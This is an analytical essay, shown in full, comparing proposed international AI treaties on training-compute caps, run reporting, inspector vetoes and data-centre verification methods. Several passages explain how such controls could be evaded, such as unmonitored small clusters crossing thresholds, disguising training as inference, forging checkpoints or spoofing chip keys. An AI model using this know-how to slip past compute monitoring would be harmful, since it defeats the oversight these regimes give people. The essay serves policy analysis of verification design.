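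The same calculation works for two of the other drafts. *A Narrow Path* would require a license for sites of 10^17 FLOP/s or more. In *Keep the Future Human*'s sample plan, chips in a fast-linked cluster of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Aguirre would also have operators report any model that runs faster than this. The table assumes that both speeds refer to 16-bit arithmetic and that developers train in 8-bit at half of full speed, as in MIRI's calculation.

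| Draft | Cluster at the lower line | Time to permission threshold | Time to hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 101 H100s | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1,010 H100s | 116 days | 32 years |

Under *A Narrow Path*, a site too small to need a licence could not practically reach either training threshold. It would have to run for more than three years before its model needed a licence, and by then the chips would be nearly obsolete. Under MIRI's draft, a cluster too small to be monitored could not practically reach the hard cap, but 16 unmonitored H100s could pass the permission threshold in a week. Failing to report that run would break the rules, but Scher and colleagues accept that people could do it and think that training on this scale probably poses minimal risk.

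The draft does not extend this calculation to its own post-training cap, which is a worse fit for the threshold at which clusters must be declared. Sixteen H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. A small group could download a strong model that existed before the agreement and, in two and a half months, give it more additional training than the draft allows anyone, using a cluster the group never had to declare. That is a normal length for a project, whereas two years would put most people off.

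### Why MIRI would cap training below existing models

MIRI set its hard cap at about a third of the compute DeepSeek had already used to train V3, and about a fifth of the estimated 5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues didn't consider either model dangerous. Their argument for the cap starts from the premise that nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take.

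Researchers can predict one result of a larger training run, the model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 relate this loss to the computation used in pre-training, so a developer can train several small models and extend the trend to a large one. But as MIRI points out, nobody can tell from the loss alone whether a model can design a pathogen or do AI research. The trend also holds only while the algorithms and the quality of the data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

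MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard. This is a reason to choose a low cap, but it would support 10^23 as well as 10^24. MIRI arrived at 10^24 by weighing that caution against the practical drawbacks of a lower cap. A lower cap would mean giving up more of AI's benefits. It would also be harder to enforce, because a run of 10^26 on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 on 1,000.

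MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after it published the draft, and expected a run of 10^24 to produce better models by then. A low starting limit leaves room for that improvement. In late 2025 MIRI also thought existing models might already be close to some dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research. It cited OpenAI's stated plan to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

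MIRI describes the result as two gambles. The first is that nobody can build a superintelligence with 10^24 operations and the algorithms known when the agreement starts. The second is that nobody can build one with 10^22 operations, which is below the level that inspectors check, even using algorithms developed illegally. A commenter on MIRI's post thought that 10^20 operations might be enough, which is 27 hours on a single H100. If that is right, no cap in any of these drafts would help, and the commenter concluded that planners should look for an approach that doesn't depend on enforcing a cap.

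Where to set the cap also depends on its purpose. Someone worried about unemployment might want a cap so low that no new model beats the existing ones. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and would accept models somewhat better than today's if it knew where the danger began. Since it doesn't, it recommends staying below the frontier.

### The case for a cap near 10^27

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre chose 10^27 because, in March 2025, it was more than anyone had used to train a model. No company would have had to withdraw a product, and the limit would have affected only the few firms able to spend around a billion dollars on a run. Aguirre presents this as a major advantage because a few large companies can comply without anyone monitoring ordinary users.

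A high cap is also much harder to break in secret. At MIRI's assumed speed, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days but would need 32 years to reach 10^27. Even 10,000 H100s would need more than three years. Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites become hard to spot somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents. To enforce a cap of 10^27, governments would therefore mostly need to find sites that are large enough to spot, provided nobody went to great lengths to conceal them. Enforcing a cap of 10^24 would require finding the small sites too.

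The drawback is that a cap of 10^27 permits a thousand times more training than a cap of 10^24, and Aguirre doesn't claim that everything below his cap is safe. He writes in Keep the Future Human that a limit on computation is unlikely to prevent a disruptive human-level AI unless the limit is quite low. He intends his cap as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence. He relies on approval rules and strict liability for the systems below it. Strict liability would make developers pay for harm even if they had not been careless, but they could avoid it by staying under a second compute limit, at least ten times lower than the cap.

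MIRI's cap has to keep the world safe even if every rule about a model's behaviour fails, and on MIRI's view of the risk, 10^27 would be reckless for that purpose. Aguirre's cap only has to catch what liability and licensing let through. The choice between them depends on whether regulators can recognise a dangerous model below the cap in time. MIRI's argument is stronger as long as nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, because an approval rule based on autonomy and intelligence requires that prediction.

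### Where 2026 models stand

Developers publish little about their training, so firm figures for the leading models of 2026 are scarce. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some of the notable models of 2025. The hardware gives a rough idea. At MIRI's assumed speed, 100,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in just over a day, 10^26 in 12 days and 10^27 in 117 days. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million such chips worldwide, so 100,000 is about half a percent of the total.

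A company with one large data centre could therefore cross every cap in these drafts within four months. Aguirre set his cap of 10^27 FLOP above all models that existed in March 2025, but some models may exceed it by December 2026. Because his limit covers the computation behind each output, those models could not legally answer a question and their owners would have to switch them off, which he probably didn't intend.

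The longer MIRI's draft is delayed, the more it permits, because any model that exists when the agreement takes effect stays legal. An agreement signed in 2027 would leave the best models of 2027 legal and limit only their further training. Scher and colleagues warn that if one of those models could do serious harm or automate much of AI research, an agreement would also have to control inference, which their draft mostly avoids doing.

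These limits are far stricter than current law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26. Both laws impose duties on developers who exceed these thresholds, while MIRI's draft would make training illegal starting far below either one.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

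The most serious objection to all these numbers is that a fixed cap gets looser every year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use the historical rate, a threefold saving in computation each year. Keep the Future Human cites a study of image recognition that found a yearly factor of 2.5, and concedes that at such a rate a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". MIRI's post on the thresholds says that more recent data point to a much faster trend, but gives no figure.

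The table shows how long it would be before a model that once needed more than 10^24 FLOP could be trained within a cap of that size. The last column assumes that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, only to illustrate a faster trend.

| Computation the model once needed | At 2.5-fold a year | At threefold a year | At tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 6 months |
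| 10^25 | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10^26 | 5 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10^27 | 7.5 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. On the threefold estimate, a developer could have matched it with 10^24 operations by early 2026, a few months after MIRI published its report, though newer open models such as gpt-oss-120B had used more computation than V3. At that rate, choosing the strictest cap, 10^24, over the loosest, 10^27, would delay developers from reaching a given level of capability by about six years, and perhaps much less.

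Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it can add new skills to a finished model with modest compute, which is why MIRI proposes a separate post-training cap. Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people from using models whose parameters are already public, but think an agreement can prevent large modifications to them. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, the cap of 10^23 operations allows training on 450 billion tokens, about 3% of what DeepSeek used in pre-training. That is too little to rebuild the model but plenty to teach it new skills. A far more efficient kind of reinforcement learning might make the cap largely ineffective, possibly with hardly any warning.

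The objection assumes that progress would continue at its old pace. The threefold estimate covers a period when thousands of researchers worked on the problem openly and could test their ideas in ever larger runs. Under a hard cap, nobody could run the largest tests, and MIRI's draft would also restrict the research itself. Progress would surely slow, though nobody has measured by how much. If progress nearly stopped, MIRI thinks scaling laws might become good enough to support reliable predictions, and negotiators could then set a cap on better grounds than they have now.

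### Lowering the cap

Every draft that sets a fixed limit also lets someone change it. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, the parties to Miotti's 2023 treaty would have to cut their hard cap by two-thirds at each annual review to keep allowing the same level of capability. Because the treaty also forbids possessing a system above the cap, every cut would outlaw models that companies had trained legally the year before, and those companies would lobby hard against it. MIRI's cap is easier to lower because it applies only to new training.

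MIRI's draft also allows a faster response, because the head of the technical body has a thirty-day emergency power. Knowing when to act is harder. The draft would use the monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP as a warning system. If models trained in that range perform better than expected for the computation they used, somebody has probably found a better algorithm, and the technical body can respond.

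Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar but more mechanical approach, in which a panel of experts would regularly revise the limit, guided by a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less computation than the previous record, the panel would lower the limit. For example, if a new model matched V3's scores with 1.1 × 10^24 operations, a third of the original amount, the panel would divide the limit by three. The researchers acknowledge that the tests are imprecise and would add a large safety margin. A margin is also necessary because the panel would learn of an improvement only after somebody had trained a model with it, and that model would still exist after the limit was lowered.

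There is also a limit to how far a cap can fall before it affects hobbyists. MIRI set its permission threshold at 10^22 partly so that they wouldn't cross it by accident. At threefold savings a year, a hard cap that started at 10^24 would have to fall to that level in a little over four years. A cap that started at 10^27 would take more than ten years, but for most of that time it would permit runs that MIRI considers far too dangerous.

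If the cap is lowered, the registration threshold for clusters has to fall too. If the technical body lowered MIRI's hard cap ninefold after two years, 16 H100s could reach it in 81 days instead of the original two years. To restore the two-year margin, the body would have to register anyone with two H100s. Revision can therefore keep up with slow progress for a few years, but not with progress at the historical rate, so the draft depends on its research restrictions being effective.

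### Perplexity as a different yardstick

A limit on model performance would avoid the problem of better algorithms, if someone could find a useful way to measure it. One candidate is perplexity, which developers can calculate for their own language models.

Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of eight means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. It is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss used in the scaling laws. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects improvements in pre-training algorithms. If a new method produces a better predictor with the same computation, the perplexity falls and the model comes closer to the limit. A developer can also measure perplexity repeatedly during a run and stop before the model reaches the limit.

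Reinforcement learning is the biggest problem for a perplexity limit. It can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer at the limit could continue this training indefinitely and the model's perplexity might never change. A count of operations at least includes that training. Gaming would also be a problem, because companies would have a strong incentive to make their models look worse on the test text, and rival states would have an even stronger one.

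Perplexity might work better as a tool for adjusting a cap on operations. If a monitored run of 3 × 10^23 operations reached the perplexity that used to take 10^24, the technical body would know that pre-training had become about three times more efficient and how far to lower the cap. It would still need other tests to detect progress in reinforcement learning.

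## What must be reported about a training run, and who can refuse it?

MIRI's draft would require governments to report every training run above the permission threshold of 10^22 FLOP before it starts, so that the draft's technical body can learn from these runs. Either the United States or China could refuse a run. Most of the other plans apply only to much larger runs, require less from developers, and let national authorities decide whether a run can go ahead.

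### A declared run from start to finish

A company training a new language model with 20 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens would need 5 × 10^23 FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is half of MIRI's hard cap. At the speed MIRI assumes, 500 H100s would finish the run in about 12 days, and at MIRI's price it would cost around $500,000.

Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the company's government files the report. It must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the technical body can ask for any further documents. The body's staff also get supervised access to the data, at the training site or through a secure system that the body has approved. The site keeps a log of who looks at what and must guard against copying and leaks. The body can refuse the run solely because its staff don't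 get enough access.

The company's 4.2 trillion tokens of data come to roughly three trillion English words. One person reading around the clock would need more than 20,000 years to finish them, so the staff would have to search and take samples. Scher and colleagues suggest looking for material meant to teach a model dangerous tasks, such as automating AI research. A purpose-built set of exercises would probably stand out, but a few thousand suspicious pages in a crawl of the whole web might not.

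The rule is hard to apply to reinforcement learning because the model generates answers to practice problems during the run, so much of the training data doesn't exist when the government files its report. The company could hand over the problems and the program that scores the answers, but the draft doesn't specify whether that would satisfy the rule.

Next, an American and a Chinese inspector must visit the training site and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and either of them can refuse the run or demand changes. The draft sets no deadline for their answer and doesn't limit the reasons they may give. The same rule applies to a run in Brazil or India, and to any run of 10^22 FLOP or more. A run at that threshold costs about $10,000 at MIRI's price, so getting two officials to the site could cost as much as the training.

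During the run, the company may make small changes that the technical body has approved beforehand, and must report each one. When training becomes unstable, engineers often lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, or return to an earlier saved copy of the model. The approved changes would have to include at least these two. If the engineers needed any other change, the run would presumably have to wait until the technical body approved it, and 500 idle chips would cost the company about $43,000 a day.

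The technical body can also ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it thinks continuing is safe.

The power to pause a run is limited because a pause order is a decision of the technical body, and either the United States or China can veto it. Read literally, the draft would let each country block a pause on its own companies' runs. Article IV also doesn't provide for an inspector to withdraw an approval. It would be safer to keep a pause in force until both countries agreed to lift it.

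Under Article XIII, the technical body's staff would test the finished model, at the body's facilities or at a registered cluster, and could give governments a summary of the results. The results would help the body decide whether to tighten the limits. Scher and colleagues also want the staff to watch for new prompting methods, which can make an old model much better without further training.

Neither article lets the technical body withdraw a finished model. If both inspectors approve a run and the final tests reveal a dangerous ability that nobody expected, the body could tighten the limits for the next run. Its head could also publish the details if that might reduce the risk of human extinction. But the company would still have the model. This gap is surprising because the agreement is based on the premise that nobody can predict what training will produce.

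### Safety plans, audits and customer records

The other plans mostly have developers submit a safety plan instead of their code and data. ControlAI's brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a licence from a national regulator for training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would submit detailed plans for reducing risks, including how they would shut down a system that proved too dangerous. The plans would have to match what companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A safety board could order the shutdown of a model, and the regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and seek criminal charges.

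ControlAI would prohibit some AI development at any scale, such as building AI systems that improve other AI systems. A small run could therefore be illegal even if its developer did not have to report it to the regulator. Applications built on a licensed model would need their own licence, and approval would be automatic unless they significantly increased the model's capabilities. Someone would have to judge whether an increase was significant, and the applicant will usually know the most about it.

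Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how governments could move in stages from the reporting rules of the time to such approvals. At first, companies would only notify the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually they might have to wait for permission, as they would for a rocket launch. Belfield expects little extra work for companies, because they already plan such expensive runs carefully. The threshold would start at 10^26 FLOP and rise over time so that the rules covered only a few of the largest models. MIRI and Aguirre, by contrast, expect to lower their limits as algorithms improve.

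In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre sorts models into tiers by how many of three properties they have: strong autonomy, strong generality and strong intelligence (matching human experts). A developer can train a model with one of these properties without reporting it to anyone. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example, since it is general but neither autonomous nor at expert level. A developer must register a model with two of the properties. For a model with all three, the developer needs an approved safety plan before training and must also show, before release, that nobody can remove the model's off switch.

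The Conditional AI Safety Treaty focuses more on checks during development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends that AI Safety Institutes or other public bodies test models at intervals the institutes approve, with access to at least some of a model's inner workings. Accredited private firms would separately audit the developer's security and risk management. They would check whether staff take safety seriously, which nuclear inspectors assess partly through interviews.

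The treaty is unclear about whether development must pause when the institutes can't tell if a model's risk is acceptable. They "should be convinced" that it is, but states have to pause development only if the institutes determine that it isn't. Often they won't be able to show either. The UK's institute has stated that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* also cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model can pass a test for a dangerous ability without being dangerous. For instance, a model that answers hard biology questions can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. The treaty would halt a lot of development if uncertainty is enough to stop a run, and very little if it isn't.

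Several plans also collect information from the companies that own the chips. The Conditional treaty would require cloud providers to report how much computation each customer used, and ControlAI would require them to check their customers' identities. An authority could then compare the providers' records with what developers report. If a developer claimed to have used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^25, and the provider's records showed 3 × 10^25, the authority would have reason to investigate.

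The comparison is much less useful when the developer owns the data centre, because the same company would write both accounts. Google, for example, trains models on its own chips. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed but anonymised usage reports and send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run. The test protects the owner's secrets because it shows only that the chip is busy, but this also means the auditor can't tell training from ordinary customer traffic.

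Aguirre relies more on hardware. In Keep the Future Human, large clusters would send the remote "governor" data about their operation along with their requests to keep computing. The Pause Button framework has a similar aim. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare limits built into chips to employers withholding income tax from wages, and later audits of computing records to tax audits. If the built-in limits worked, a regulator could stop a run without first detecting a violation. But no tamper-resistant version of this hardware exists yet.

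### Two runs under every draft

A run a hundred times larger than the company's run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would cost about $50 million at MIRI's price and take 10,000 H100s about 58 days. Both runs are pre-training runs for new general-purpose models, and neither uses a special exemption.

| Plan | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Reported, needs approval | Banned | American and Chinese inspectors for the smaller run |
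| 2023 treaty | Allowed if the developer shows safeguards | Banned | National governments |
| *A Narrow Path* | Free | Licensed | National regulator |
| Keep the Future Human | Free, unless the model has at least two of the three strong properties | Registered, and needs approval if the model has all three | National authority, plus the remote governor for the larger cluster |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Depends on the threshold | Audited under a threshold of 10^25 or lower | AI Safety Institutes, with states enforcing a pause |
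| Pause Button framework | Free at the example limit of 10^25 | Closer scrutiny or a ban | The body that sets the limit |
| Belfield | Free | Free | Nobody, since both are below 10^26 |

The plans disagree most about the larger run. It is 50 times MIRI's hard cap, and a government that knowingly allowed it would break MIRI's agreement. Belfield's scheme would not require the company to report it. Much of this disagreement comes from the plans' different purposes. Belfield mainly wants governments to know about the few most powerful models, while MIRI wants to stop anyone from building a more powerful one.

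Several plans leave the smaller run unrestricted, but the data centre may still have duties. Its 500 H100s run at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, five times the level at which ControlAI would require a compute licence. The operator would have to know who the customer was but wouldn't need permission for the customer's run. The cluster is too small for Aguirre's remote governor, which would apply from about 1,010 H100s. The governor would cover the larger run, which uses 10,000 H100s and would stop if its permission weren't renewed.

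Under the Conditional treaty, the answer depends on a computation threshold that the institutes haven't chosen. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists earlier proposals with thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25. At 10^21, the institutes would audit both models, and at 10^25 only the larger one. They could also add other measures to the threshold or change how they count computation, so a developer couldn't tell from the text whether the treaty applied to the smaller run.

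MIRI's draft would prohibit the smaller run if the company started from an existing model instead of training a new one. Training DeepSeek's V3 further with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be post-training, which the draft prohibits above 10^23 FLOP, so the two inspectors couldn't approve it.

A new model can also exceed this limit. Suppose the company uses 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training and the remaining 1.5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning. The total hasn't changed, but the reinforcement learning exceeds the post-training cap as Article II defines it. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that they meant this cap for models created before the agreement. The article doesn't contain that restriction, so the inspectors would have to decide whether to apply the cap as written or only to the models it was meant for.

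### Trade secrets and vetoes

Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would read the training code of each other's companies. Inspectors can't take data or storage devices off the site, but they can remember what they read, and a good engineer could learn a lot from a day with a competitor's code. The data might also include medical records, bank details or, in a military project, classified documents.

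The approved list removes part of this problem. If developers can use only techniques that the technical body already knows, their code shouldn't contain a secret breakthrough. Their remaining secrets are how they choose and clean their data and how they keep thousands of chips working together. Companies guard these closely, but they matter less to a rival that has to obey the same cap.

Scher and colleagues also cite the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the sensor readings from their missile tests and had to supply any equipment needed to play them back. So rivals have accepted intrusive checks on weapons far more important to them than a $500,000 language model. The comparison is imperfect because training code shows how to build the model, while sensor readings show how a missile flew.

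The draft is inconsistent about who may receive the information once it is reported. Article XIII keeps governments from getting models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. The body can demand checkpoints, so if it obtained a French company's model, Article X would require it to share the model with both governments, while Article XIII would prohibit this without the owner's consent. The drafters probably meant Article XIII to take priority, but a French negotiator would want that stated in the agreement.

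Checkpoints are also a security risk while the technical body holds them. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal groups or dishonest employees. A technical body with models from many companies would attract better-funded thieves. MIRI's draft calls for the body to have "robust security practices" without specifying them. Keeping checkpoints at the training site whenever possible would be safer than collecting them in one place.

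Other plans would expose less information. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human describes "attested training", in which hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation that went into a model. The proof would show that a developer trained on the data it had declared, but somebody would still have to judge whether that data was acceptable. Under the Conditional treaty, a country's own institute could inspect a model and share only its findings. Britain and the United States have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so this can work between allies. Washington would find it harder to accept a Chinese institute's findings about a model that no American had examined.

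The vetoes are harder to defend than the loss of secrecy. The United States and China could each refuse all of the other's training runs without giving a reason. The threat of retaliation would probably keep both fairly reasonable, but it would not protect a developer in France or India. That developer's government could raise a dispute under Article XI, and the country accused of misusing its veto would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The case would then go to the Executive Council, where the United States and China decide by consensus, so the country that blocked the run could also block the complaint.

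If the drafters are right about the risk, an unfair refusal does little harm, because people could keep using existing models, while one wrongly approved run might end in disaster. Someone who thinks a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP is harmless will see two governments controlling everyone else's AI industry. The drafters could reduce the unfairness and keep the double approval by requiring written reasons and a decision within, say, two weeks, and by presuming approval for a standard recipe on ordinary data. The draft already presumes approval for chip sales between members, and it allows similar presumptions for activities such as medical technology.

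### Regulators who are not independent

*A Narrow Path* gives national regulators powers up to dissolving a company and auctioning its assets. Chinese regulators lack the political independence the plan assumes, and their leaders may want an AI company to succeed. A regulator might start by overlooking a small error in one company's report and end up helping to conceal a forbidden run.

China's enforcement record gives some reason for concern. The two main bodies that enforce its AI rules, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology, tend to do so in campaigns that follow political priorities. Local officials' careers also depend partly on growth and investment, which can discourage strict enforcement. During the national air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry.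 Officials could have the same reason to protect an AI company with a large data centre, since it could be as valuable to a province as a steelworks.

Companies may not oversee themselves adequately. The Chinese retailer Pinduoduo, for example, released apps that exploited security holes in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and its internal controls were too weak to prevent this. If a licence relies on the applicant's own risk plan, somebody inside the company must be able to object when managers ignore the plan.

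But pollution reporting improved after the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. The teams were independent of the people they were checking, though not of the Party. A treaty could provide for similar independence, with competent national staff whose work outsiders can verify, as in China's civil nuclear industry.

The problem exists in the United States as well as China. Keep the Future Human recounts that a 2023 American executive order required developers to register models above 10^26 FLOP, and that the government later rescinded it. A national reporting duty gives other countries little assurance if a later president can cancel it, even if the officials who run it are honest.

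MIRI's draft depends much less on national regulators. A Chinese company's run needs an American inspector's signature, and vice versa. The rivalry between the two countries gives each inspector a strong reason to look closely, but it also makes unfair vetoes more likely. Keep the Future Human proposes that operators first report their computation to both a national and an international agency. Later, the chips would send the figures directly to the international agency, so a captured regulator could no longer change them on the way, provided that nobody had tampered with the chips.

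The objection applies more strongly to ControlAI's brief and the Conditional treaty. Both rely on AI Safety Institutes, which ControlAI would turn into independent regulators. When the Observatory published its recommendations in 2025, China had no official national institute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* mentions five Chinese organisations that together did similar work, so negotiators would first have to settle whose judgement counted. Neither plan requires testing teams with members from several countries, which would make a false result harder to arrange.

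Foreign inspectors and joint teams can correct a false report, but they won't be at the site of a run that a government never declared. To find that run, somebody has to check what the chips are being used for.

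## How are registered sites inspected?

An inspector at a registered data centre has to check that the declared chips are still there and that nobody is using them to train a forbidden model. The first task is mostly counting, but the second is much harder because training and inference both consist of long series of multiplications and look much the same from outside the chip.

Under Article VII of MIRI's draft, states accept continuous checks on all chip use at registered clusters. The article lists six methods: resident inspectors; tamper-proof cameras; measurements of power, heat and network traffic; mechanisms on the chips; operators' declarations of their work; and reruns of that work. The technical body would choose among these and could add others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cheater will target the check that is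 easiest to evade. A perfect count of the chips is therefore of little use if inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. In an earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest comparing a random sample of chips with the register. Between visits, cameras would monitor the racks, and guards would check everything that enters or leaves. MIRI's draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any registered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, so that visits are practical.

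The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. According to Scher and colleagues, it has over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. That is about two cameras per facility. A data centre with 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would need many more cameras, because it has 12,500 servers to watch.

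The drafters also cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors at the gates could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, but they could not enter the plants. An AI chip fits in a rucksack, so guards at a data centre would have to search people as well as lorries.

Chips might eventually report their own locations. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply to calculate the farthest away it could be. The chip would sign the reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. NVIDIA's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a major state. They estimate that this method would take two to four years to develop.

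### Finding out what the chips are doing

The simplest check is to let inspectors read the code. This needs little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often make up for tools that do not exist yet. But it exposes trade secrets, and inspectors still have to confirm that the chips are running the code they were shown.

The drafters cite American examples of resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and meat producers can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. Those inspectors work for the US government, whereas some of the inspectors in an American data centre would presumably be Chinese. Arms-control inspections between rivals have been much less frequent. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. That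 may be enough for missiles, which change slowly, but an operator can switch a cluster from inference to training between visits.

In an early paper on AI verification, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expected less from site visits. They thought that inspectors could assess a data centre's size, but that detecting a forbidden training run would probably require chips that log their own activity. Without such logs, an inspector has to rely on what the operator reports.

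Under MIRI's draft, operators declare the work they have done and inspectors rerun parts of it to check. The operator records everything needed to repeat the work, including the code, the data, the settings and regular checkpoints of the model. An inspector picks random segments, restarts each from its checkpoint and compares the result with the next recorded checkpoint. If all segments were equally long and the operator had falsified 1% of them, 300 random reruns would have a 95% chance of including at least one falsified segment.

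The reruns need a computer that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and operate it. The inspected side would control the room around it, blocking radio signals and letting out only a short result, such as a pass or a fail. Chips don't always give exactly the same result twice, so inspectors have to accept small differences. An operator might also construct false checkpoints that pass. Scher and Thiergart estimated that development would take one to five years.

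### Accounting for every operation

A successful rerun shows that the declared work happened, but the chips may have done other work too. To rule that out, inspectors would compare the total declared work with the most the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues list three signs of hidden work: declared jobs that take longer than they should, chips that draw more power than those jobs need, and unexpected patterns in the measurements.

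Honest operators' declarations would also differ from the computation their chips performed, because chips often recompute intermediate results during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector has to decide whether the extra FLOP went to recomputation or to another model.

How much of a site's computing capacity inspectors can leave unexplained depends on the hard cap. At the speed MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100s do about 3.1 × 10^27 operations a year. MIRI's cap of 10^24 is 0.03% of that, so inspectors would have to account for 99.97% of the site's capacity to rule out one forbidden run. With a cap of 10^27, as in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, they could leave almost a third unexplained. A lower cap also means more reruns. If 0.03% of the work were falsified, inspectors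 would need more than 9,000 reruns for a 95% chance of catching it.

Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to detect violations that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s would do about 10^25 operations in two months. Baker and colleagues warn that power and heat sensors could miss smaller jobs, which may fall within the sensors' margin of error. The methods therefore suit drafts with looser limits better than they suit MIRI's draft.

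Measurements are more useful for detecting changes. An inspector could read the code for an approved job, record its power use and network traffic as a baseline, and then watch only the measurements. If they shifted, the inspector would ask to see the code again. Scher and Thiergart think that if no inspector had read the code first, a state could disguise training as inference by making it perhaps 20% slower, a delay it could easily tolerate. Every major software update would require a new baseline.

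The sensors could be used for spying, so Baker and colleagues recommend simple designs that both sides have examined. The inspected state would scan the devices and take apart a random sample.

### Checks built into the chips

A chip that securely recorded its own work would solve much of this problem, because it could certify which code and data had produced a model without revealing either to the inspector. Baker and colleagues consider this potentially the most precise method but doubt that current chips are secure enough. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Flaws in a chip's hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust security features designed by NVIDIA, and the United States would have to trust those designed by Huawei.

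An intermediate option is to put a simpler, secure processor beside each existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record the chip's activity or control which other chips it exchanges data with. Scher and Thiergart consider this much easier than redesigning the AI chips, but somebody would still have to make and fit the enclosures.

### Slowing the links between chips

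Inspectors could make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast chips exchange data, instead of measuring what the chips do. Article VII allows the technical body to do this. The approach would rely on a difference in how training and inference depend on data exchange, which Meta's 405-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 illustrates clearly.

Meta trained the model on many groups of chips, most of which had 128 H100s. Each group had a copy of the model and worked on different data. After each step, which took about 6.2 seconds, the groups had to combine the parameter changes they had calculated. At two bytes per parameter, each group's changes came to roughly 810 gigabytes, so Scher and Thiergart calculate that each group had to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second.

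For inference, the groups don't need to exchange anything. A group of 128 H100s can read about 40,000 tokens of users' text per second, which at 17 bits per token takes 85 kilobytes per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. An inspector could have the fast links between groups replaced with slow ones and use cameras to check that nobody changes them, without seeing any code.

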